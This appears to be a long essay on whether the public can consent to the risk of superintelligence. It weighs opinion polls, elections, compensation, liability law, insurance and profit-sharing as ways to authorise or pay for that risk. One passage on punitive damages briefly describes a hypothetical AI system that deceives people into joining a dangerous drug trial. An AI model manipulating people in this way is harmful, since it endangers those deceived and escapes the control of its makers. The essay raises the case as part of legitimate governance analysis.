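In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a separate petition. That is about one person in 110,000 worldwide, so the signatures alone do not amount to public buy-in. The statement does not specify how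 strong the support would have to be, in which countries, or who would measure it.

Opinion polls are one way to measure it. The institute commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. A year later the firm ran a smaller poll, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) covers the speed of AI progress, as does a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, which Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll that asked about extinction.

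| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether to develop AI far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks | 64% said never, or only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI progress | 63% too quick, 19% about right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
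| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered US voters | Human extinction because of AI | 27% thought it likely |
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Mousicos | Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% opposed it |

These results make it very hard for a developer to claim that the American public supports a race to superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, only 5% wanted AI at or above expert level "as quickly as possible" (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). But most respondents did not oppose advanced AI in all circumstances. Only 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 58% thought that ending disease, ageing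 and death was a good reason to develop it.

The answers are less firm than they look. In the 2025 survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Among those who knew least about what AI can do, 39% also supported unrestricted development. Of all respondents, 23% called human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI, perhaps because the double negative confused them.

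Poll results also depend on how questions are worded. On 10 September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. About 80% chose the careful approach, but they agreed little on who should regulate AI.

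People may also change their minds when they hear more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. The audience was hardly typical, since they had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But if an hour can change newcomers' estimates this much, a poll of people who have barely considered the question may not predict what they would think after a proper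 debate.

Pollsters rarely, if ever, ask what probability of catastrophe people would accept, which is the figure a regulator would most need. Regulators can't infer that figure from public opposition to AI. Suppose one voter thinks the risk of extinction is 20% and would accept 5%, while another thinks it is 1% and would accept only 0.1%. Both would tell a pollster they oppose superintelligence, but only the first would change sides if developers proved that the risk was 1%.

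### Can polls or elections authorise the risk?

A poll can show that the public has not agreed to a risk, but even a favourable poll could not authorise that risk. Respondents spend a few minutes on questions that a sponsor has chosen, they don't hear one another's arguments, and no one has to act on the result. For the same reasons, 58% opposition to superintelligence is not a legal ban. But developers are the ones who need authorisation, and they don't gain it just because the evidence of public refusal is weak.

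An ordinary election is binding, but it is rarely a decision about AI. In the poll that Jain reports, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Voters in both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, yet they ranked AI last of 13 issues. Neither party is widely trusted on AI. Labow found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

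The pattern extends beyond the United States. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was the least effective theme. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. That may be a good way to win stricter laws, but electing a government to protect jobs does not show how much risk of extinction voters would accept. A referendum on AI alone would be better evidence, though the Austrian case shows that even a referendum on a single question can become a vote on the government.

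### There is no world electorate

The hardest objection is that an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere, and no electorate includes everyone. Austria faced a small version of this problem. It refused nuclear power for itself, but Austrians had no vote on the reactor that Czechoslovakia started in 1985 at Dukovany, less than 50 kilometres from the border, or on the Chernobyl plant, whose fallout reached Austria in 1986.

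A vote in the United States would cover many of the leading AI companies but only about 4% of the world's people. Roughly 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, so a bare majority on that turnout would be 78 million, or about 1% of humanity. These voters could legitimately forbid their own companies to build superintelligence, but they could accept the risk only for themselves. Even a well-meaning American majority could be exercising unaccountable power over people in other countries.

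An agreement among states would cover far more people, and governments could enforce it. A treaty between the United States and China could restrain most frontier development, but the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's population, so it would not authorise them to impose the risk on everyone else. A treaty open to every country would have a better claim, but many governments don't represent their citizens, and counting each state equally gives small countries disproportionate weight. Two-thirds of the members of the United Nations could outvote the rest while containing less than a tenth of the world's people.

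A worldwide citizens' assembly would represent individuals more equally. Organisers would choose members by lottery, let them question experts with opposing views, and ask them to decide how much risk is tolerable. In an assembly of 1,000, about 180 members would come from India and 40 from the United States. A smaller assembly met in 2021, when 100 people chosen by lottery for the Global Assembly discussed climate change and presented a declaration at the United Nations summit in Glasgow, though no government had to follow it. An assembly on AI would also have no power to enforce its decision, and whoever chose the speakers could influence the result, as the Harvard event suggests. Most people would also have had no part in choosing the members and no way to remove them.

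These methods could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An assembly could propose a limit on risk, states could adopt it by treaty, and national legislatures could then vote on it and give a regulator the power to enforce it. This would still fall short of the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Häggström considers a reasonable minimum. But it would give the farmer some say and a body to complain to, neither of which exists today.

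The need for wider agreement grows with the share of the danger that falls on outsiders. Most victims of a reactor accident would probably live in the country that built the reactor or in its neighbours. If an American company caused human extinction, about 96% of the victims would live outside the United States. Someone might still call this standard impossibly strict, since countries burn coal and build reactors without asking the world, but people in low-lying countries have a fair complaint about the coal.

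### People whom the majority would leave to die

Majorities also block good technologies, and people can die as a result. After the Zwentendorf vote, Austrian utilities built a coal and gas power station nearby, partly as a replacement. The people who breathed its smoke had as much claim to protection as those who feared a meltdown. The nuclear plant would have produced roughly 5 billion kilowatt hours of electricity a year. By the American estimate of 10 to 200 deaths per 10 billion kilowatt hours of coal power, producing all of that electricity with coal would have killed 5 to 100 people a year.

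A patient with an incurable disease could make the same complaint about a ban on superintelligence. The majority can lift the ban later, but that will be too late for anyone who has died in the meantime. For the patient, a launch and a delay may both be irreversible.

This complaint gives the patient a strong claim to be heard, but not a right to an early launch, because the launch would endanger everyone else too. A majority that refuses denies the patient a benefit, but it is also refusing a risk to its own members' lives.

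But a majority that refuses out of ignorance, or without considering the people who might be saved, has not treated those people as equals. Patients should therefore be able to make their case before the vote, and any ban should leave room for narrower medical AI that poses much less danger. The ban should also set a fixed date for another vote, so that it doesn't outlast the evidence that justified it.

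## Could compensation license the risk?

When a government needs a field for a new railway, the owner usually can't refuse to sell, but the government has to pay for the land. Many people would call this fair even to an owner who voted against the railway. An AI developer, or a government that approved a launch, might try to treat risk the same way, by paying the people exposed to it instead of getting their consent.

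### Paying for harm, paying for exposure and not paying

Suppose a factory gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of a fatal lung disease, so that on average one of them will die. Suppose also that the law values a death at $10 million. If the factory has to pay for harm done, it waits to see who dies and pays that person's family $10 million. If it has to pay for exposure, it gives each neighbour $10,000 at the start and owes nothing more if any of them die.

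The Kaldor–Hicks test requires neither payment. A project passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The factory passes if its owners and customers gain more than $10 million, even if the neighbours receive nothing. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of the test in 1939, and it underlies much cost-benefit analysis.

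The test shows whether a project's gains exceed its losses, but not whether the losers have a complaint. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) applies a similar test to aircraft noise. Noisy flights should continue only if passengers gain more than the airport's neighbours lose, but the passengers should then actually compensate the neighbours through their fares. If a new AI model made its users a trillion dollars richer, they could easily afford to compensate a farmer who hardly uses AI, but until someone does, the farmer bears the risk without sharing in the gains.

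Some contractualists would permit risky activities if those harmed are compensated afterwards. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities because they are risky would often mean giving up too much, and that requiring compensation for the resulting harms is a reasonable compromise. Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer discusses, would allow a risk only if compensation is guaranteed to reasonably reduce the harm to any victims. A developer could guarantee this for a cyberattack that closes a hospital's booking system for a day, but nobody could for a catastrophe that leaves no one to pay or receive compensation.

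### A broken arm for $2,000

Nozick calls compensation "full" if it leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He then asks why the law should forbid any act whose victims receive full compensation, and gives two main answers.

One objection is that full compensation divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a driver would pay up to $1,000 to cross a landowner's field, and the landowner would accept anything above $100. If they bargained beforehand, they would probably settle somewhere in between. If the driver may cross first and pay full compensation later, the landowner gets $100 and the driver keeps the other $900. Nozick calls the price they would have bargained for "market compensation", and thinks the only accurate way to find it is to let people bargain. An AI company that launched a system without people's permission and paid them just enough to offset their risk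 would similarly keep all the remaining gains.

The other reason not to allow harm in exchange for compensation is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", the same person would spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay extra to cover the victim's fear, but a law that allowed such attacks would also frighten people who were never attacked, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick contrasts this with someone who might borrow your car and compensate you fully, which would cause you little fear.

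Nozick does let payment replace consent when consent is impossible or very expensive to obtain, the act does not cause this kind of fear, and its benefits are great enough. AI developers could say that asking eight billion people is expensive and that the benefits are enormous. But many people do fear an AI catastrophe, and Nozick admits he has no precise rule for how great the benefits must be. He also points out that many acts can be frightening together even if each is too unlikely to cause harm to worry anyone, and this fairly describes a long series of AI releases.

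For acts that only risk harm, Nozick considers three policies: forbidding them, making people pay those they actually harm, and making them pay everyone they endanger. Paying everyone seems the fairest alternative to a ban, but working out who owes what to whom would be enormously expensive. A dead person can't receive compensation, so Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to whatever their estates would receive. With a 1% chance of a $10 million payout, that right would be worth up to $100,000. This works for road deaths, but after human extinction there would be no court, defendant or estate, so the right to a payout would be worthless from the start.

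Nozick also considers whether people who forbid a risky activity must compensate those they stop. He thinks a society that bars someone with epilepsy from driving may owe that person the cost of taxis, because almost everyone else is allowed to drive. But a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for forbidding an unusually dangerous process if the owner has other ways to make a profit. By that reasoning, the public could forbid a risky new model without compensating the AI company, if the company could still sell its existing models.

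### Harm that nobody can repair

Some losses may rule out a risk whatever the developer offers to pay. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm (2018) proposes a "Reparability Principle" intended to prevent large catastrophes without stopping progress. It has two versions. Under the first, it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing. The second covers harm that people could repair in principle but that no payment would make up for. Under this version, it is wrong to risk more of that harm than people could realistically repair.

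The first version need not forbid driving, because a fatal crash, though permanent for the person killed, does not destroy humankind as extinction would. The second version could apply to a cyberattack on electricity grids. Engineers can restore power to one city within days, but if an AI system destroyed the transformers of a hundred cities at once, there might be too few spare parts and engineers to restore power before people died.

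The principle explains why compensation seems irrelevant when somebody risks human extinction. But it appears to forbid even a one in 10³⁰ chance of extinction, which would bring back the problem of paralysis. To be usable, it needs a minimum probability, or at least a requirement of credible evidence, as the precautionary principle does.

### The girl in Azerbaijan

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) makes the most direct case for paying people exposed to AI risk. Its example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would bear her share of the risk from superintelligence, so the paper argues that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits if it goes well.

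They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people exposed to someone else's risky activity. The compensation would cover the probable harm, and the case for it is strongest when full payment afterwards is impossible or unlikely. It may be impossible because the victim would be dead, or because whoever caused the harm would lack the money or insurance to pay.

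Bostrom and colleagues also warn that if the law charges inventors for all the risks they create but doesn't reward them for the benefits they often bring to strangers, they may give up projects that would do more good than harm. This is a sound objection to charging a vaccine laboratory for every conceivable accident, but it is weaker for an AI company with hundreds of millions of users, which already collects a large part of the benefit through its prices.

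The principle sets out what developers owe if they impose a risk. It doesn't permit them to impose any risk they can pay for, and a developer who cited it as permission would be assuming the point in dispute.

### What would the risk cost?

Purely as an illustration, the table applies Jones's figure of $10 million per life to everyone alive, using some of the limits and estimates from earlier sections.

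| Chance of death | Where the figure comes from | Payment to each person | Total for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's proposed yearly limit | 10 cents | $800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | British yearly limit for one person | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 0.4% | Forecasters with strong records, this century | $40,000 | $320 trillion |
| 1% | The taxi driver's jump | $100,000 | $800 trillion |
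| 3% | AI experts in the same tournament, this century | $300,000 | $2,400 trillion |

If the risk were as low as Russell's limit, developers could afford to compensate everyone for it, but it would be hard to deliver ten cents to each person. Nozick noticed a similar problem with pollution that costs every American 20 cents. No individual would sue over such a small sum, even though the total is large. A public body could collect the total of $800 million from developers and spend it on something that benefits everyone, such as vaccines.

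At 1%, the total is nearly seven times the world's annual output, more than any company or government could pay. Even if one could, money can't compensate everyone when everyone is exposed, because it only gives people a claim on goods that somebody else would otherwise have had. Humanity as a whole can't be compensated unless the AI itself makes the world richer.

The price is also unreliable for large risks. Economists estimate the value of a life from small risks, often using the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If the price rose in proportion to the risk, people would accept certain death for $10 million. Almost nobody would, because they wouldn't be alive to spend the money.

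Jones's growth model shows where the method breaks down. When γ is 2, well-being starts at six units and can never exceed seven, and someone who consumes c times as much as today has 7 − 1/c units. Higher consumption makes up for a risk p of death if:

(1 − p) · (7 − 1/c) = 6

The next table compares the solution with the simple method, which values a year of life at six years' consumption, so each 1% of risk counts as a loss of 6% of consumption.

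| Risk of death | Permanent rise in consumption needed, simple method | Rise needed when γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 6.5% |
| 3% | 18% | 23% |
| 10% | 60% | 200% |
| 14% | 84% | 4,200% |
| 15% | 90% | No rise is enough |

So the simple price is roughly right for a 1% risk, too low for 10% and meaningless above about 14%. If Häggström's double-digit estimate of the chance of extinction is correct, a person with these preferences might not accept the risk for any sum.

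Even for smaller risks, societies may not behave as the method predicts. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its yearly output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. By the method, removing the whole risk would have been worth more than 30% of output. The comparison is rough because lockdowns removed only part of the danger, but it is another reason not to treat $10 million as the price people would agree to.

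### Is a poor person's risk cheaper?

People with less money generally pay less for safety, and accept less for danger, because they need the money more. Suppose a programmer earns $100,000 a year and a farmer earns $2,000. If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, a 1% risk that costs $100,000 for the programmer costs only $2,000 for the farmer. The world's average income is about a sixth of America's, so the total cost of a 1% risk would fall from $800 trillion to around $130 trillion. The danger would be just as large, but it would look cheaper because most of the people exposed to it are poor.

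A single price for everyone avoids that insult, but it would be worth far more to poorer people. A payment of $100,000 would be a year's income for the programmer and 50 years' income for the farmer, who might accept it gladly while the programmer refused. As with the Appalachian miners, the farmer might do so out of need, and it would be odd to conclude that the risk had become acceptable because the poorer half of the world could not afford to turn the money down.

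Spending on safety raises the same question of who pays for whom. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) observes that Jones's work does not specify who would do the spending, and considers a version in which each national government spends on behalf of its own citizens. A poor country could then buy little protection. Its people would benefit from whatever protection rich countries bought, but would have no way to make those countries buy enough.

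### When an offer of money backfires

Payment can also make people less willing to accept a risk. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people around Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a nuclear waste site (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). Without any mention of money, 50.8% of respondents said they would accept the site. Acceptance fell to 24.6% when the economists added that the Swiss parliament would pay each resident roughly $2,000 to $6,500 a year, and offering more made almost no difference.

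Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the offer of money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Switzerland had to put its nuclear waste somewhere, and many people were willing to accept it for the country's sake but not for money. Residents may instead have taken a generous offer as a sign of serious danger, though few said so when asked.

Later evidence shows that payment does not always backfire. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues used a randomised choice experiment and found that people accepted nuclear power less readily when it might mean a waste site nearby. Some wanted the electricity but not their share of the burden, and economic incentives reduced this free-riding.

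The Swiss result may not carry over to AI, because few people feel a civic duty to help a private company build superintelligence. If there is no such duty to displace, an offer of money might do less harm. A more important difference is that the Swiss were considering an offer they could reject, and some did. People would have no such choice if a company launched its system first and then sent everyone a cheque.

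### Making developers pay in court

Under negligence law, a victim seeking compensation must usually prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this standard is too narrow for AI. Courts ask whether a driver who hit someone was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew the tests were inadequate.

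Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, under which someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. If an AI system caused $50 million of damage, its victims could recover the money from the developer without proving carelessness. The prospect of paying would also give the developer, who knows most about the system, a reason to go beyond standard precautions when these were not good enough.

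But this stops working once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. At $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. A company that would go bankrupt at a fraction of that sum has no financial reason to care whether the accident kills one million people or ten million. And, as Weil points out, no one would be left to sue after human extinction. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it favoured holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, but Weil objects that this can't deter the worst ones.

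Weil proposes charging developers for the worst risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's losses. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. In Weil's example, an AI system manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. The volunteers' injuries might be modest, but the system's deceit would show that its makers had released something they could not control.

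Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the 2026 breach, and the court found that running such a test carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected harm would be ten deaths, or $100 million if each life is valued at $10 million. If only one in ten decisions to run such a test led to a lawsuit, the court would have to multiply the award by ten, to $1 billion, for developers to face the full expected cost.

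The method therefore depends on how often small accidents precede large ones. Weil says that if there are 1,000 of these warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. Suppose the most a company and its insurers could pay is $100 billion. A thousand warning shots would then cover a $100 trillion catastrophe, or 10 million deaths at $10 million each. Covering the deaths of all eight billion people would take 800,000 warning shots, far more than anyone expects.

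Developers might also learn to prevent the warning shots without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model not to deceive people in ways that lead to lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants courts to award the highest damages when preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but judges would have to estimate probabilities on which AI experts disagree by a factor of a hundred or more.

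Weil also concedes that liability does not cover some dangers. A laboratory that publishes its methods may push its rivals to rush, but a victim of a rival's system could not sue that laboratory. If warning shots proved rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as regulators do for drugs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he disagrees with Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil has a good case for ordinary accidents and middling disasters, but the arithmetic of warning shots favours his opponents on extinction.

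Punitive damages also do little for the people exposed. In the Hugging Face example, the award would go to Hugging Face, even though the court based the amount on the danger to a million other people. A legislature could direct the money to a public fund instead, as some American states do with part of such awards.

### The nuclear bargain

American law on nuclear accidents does almost the opposite, guaranteeing payment but limiting liability. Under the 1957 law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge. Together, the insurance and these payments provide up to $16.3 billion for one accident. Above this limit the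 industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide further help. In return for the limit, the owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

The scheme can pay people quickly. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, coverage was available by the time the governor recommended in 1979 that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area around Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. The accident cost the insurers a total of about $71 million, far below the limit.

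The Congressional Research Service reports that Fukushima has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while American law would limit the nuclear industry's liability for a similar accident at three reactors to $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because the industry does not pay the full cost of the risk it creates. Supporters reply that victims might otherwise wait years for compensation that a bankrupt company could not pay.

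A similar scheme for AI would cover little of the harm from a catastrophe. At $10 million per life, $16.3 billion would cover 1,630 deaths. The nuclear scheme also spreads the cost across 95 reactors, whereas only a few companies build frontier AI. Weil rejects a cap on liability, arguing that it makes sense only if liability exists mainly to pay victims. Nuclear regulators know how to make a plant safe and can enforce that directly, so they rely less on the fear of lawsuits. Nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

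*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm, but suggests that a federal body could offer one to AI companies it certifies for documenting their safety practices thoroughly. This might get better records out of secretive companies, but it would weaken their financial reason to prevent disasters that cost more than the cap. A better lesson the paper takes from nuclear law is that an operator with poor security stays liable when a third party causes the harm. Under such a rule, an AI company that guarded its model badly would have to pay for an attack by someone who stole it. Europe has no common rule of this kind for AI, since it abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

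### Compulsory insurance

Nozick asked how anyone could be free to impose risks on people they could not compensate, and why some people should "bear the costs of others' freedom". The usual answer is compulsory insurance, which is why drivers must carry it. In a talk, Weil proposed extending it to AI, with requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

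Insurance pays victims, and it discourages carelessness if insurers charge careless developers more. Insurers would also have their own reason to inspect a company's security before covering it, and might find faults the company had ignored.

But insurers can protect the public only up to the amount they cover. After more than six decades of commercial nuclear power, they still offer American sites no more than $500 million each. They would probably be at least as cautious about AI, because it has no long accident record and one flaw could appear in many copies of a model at once. An insurer that can lose at most $500 million also has no reason to charge extra for the chance that a model kills everyone, so its premium would reflect only smaller risks, such as an expensive data breach.

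If a risk is too large to insure, a law could forbid the activity until somebody found a way to cover it. Nozick worried that a general ban on uninsured risks would destroy ordinary liberty, because so much of what people do endangers others a little. A ban on only those training runs that cost billions of dollars would avoid most of that objection.

### A share of the profits

If compensating everyone requires new wealth, AI itself is the obvious source. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The income alone would require a world economy more than 50 times the size of today's. They also argue that now is a good time to agree to share this wealth, because nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people would rather have a guaranteed share than a small chance of a fortune,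 just as they would rather insure their house than risk losing it in a fire.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", by which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of the world's output. More recent ideas would take effect before profits grew that large. In May 2025 Amodei suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. When OpenAI restructured that October, its non-profit foundation received a stake of about a quarter of the company, which it can use to fund charitable work.

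None of these comes close to the prices calculated earlier. Suppose AI companies earned $1 trillion a year and a 3% tax on that was divided equally among everyone on Earth. Each person would get $3.75 a year, which at $10 million per life would pay for a yearly risk of about 1 in 2.7 million. The forecasters' estimate of extinction risk, spread over the century, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, and compensating for that would cost $500 per person each year. A tax paid to the American government might also never reach the girl in Azerbaijan, and a charity could help her but would have no obligation to do so.

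Guaranteeing each person a larger share would go some way towards meeting Hansson's condition that everyone exposed must get a fair part of the advantages. The share would still have to leave people better off than the alternatives would. For example, the 10-year-old boy's share would have to be worth more to him than the years of life he could expect to lose from an early launch.

Profit-sharing also does little to deter recklessness, because two equally profitable companies pay the same amount even if one is a hundred times more dangerous. It may help slightly by reducing the profit from winning the race. To deter recklessness properly, the payment would have to rise with the risk. A government could charge for each release according to an independent estimate of its danger and divide the money among everyone exposed. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would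 cost the developer $80 billion, and halving the risk would save it $40 billion. A 1% chance would cost $800 trillion, which would effectively ban the release.

Such a charge would compensate the people exposed to the risk and deter the developer. But somebody would have to estimate the risk, and every company would have billions of dollars to gain by disputing the estimate. A rich enough company could also pay the $80 billion and go ahead, and the farmer, unlike the people of Wolfenschiessen, would have no way to refuse the money.
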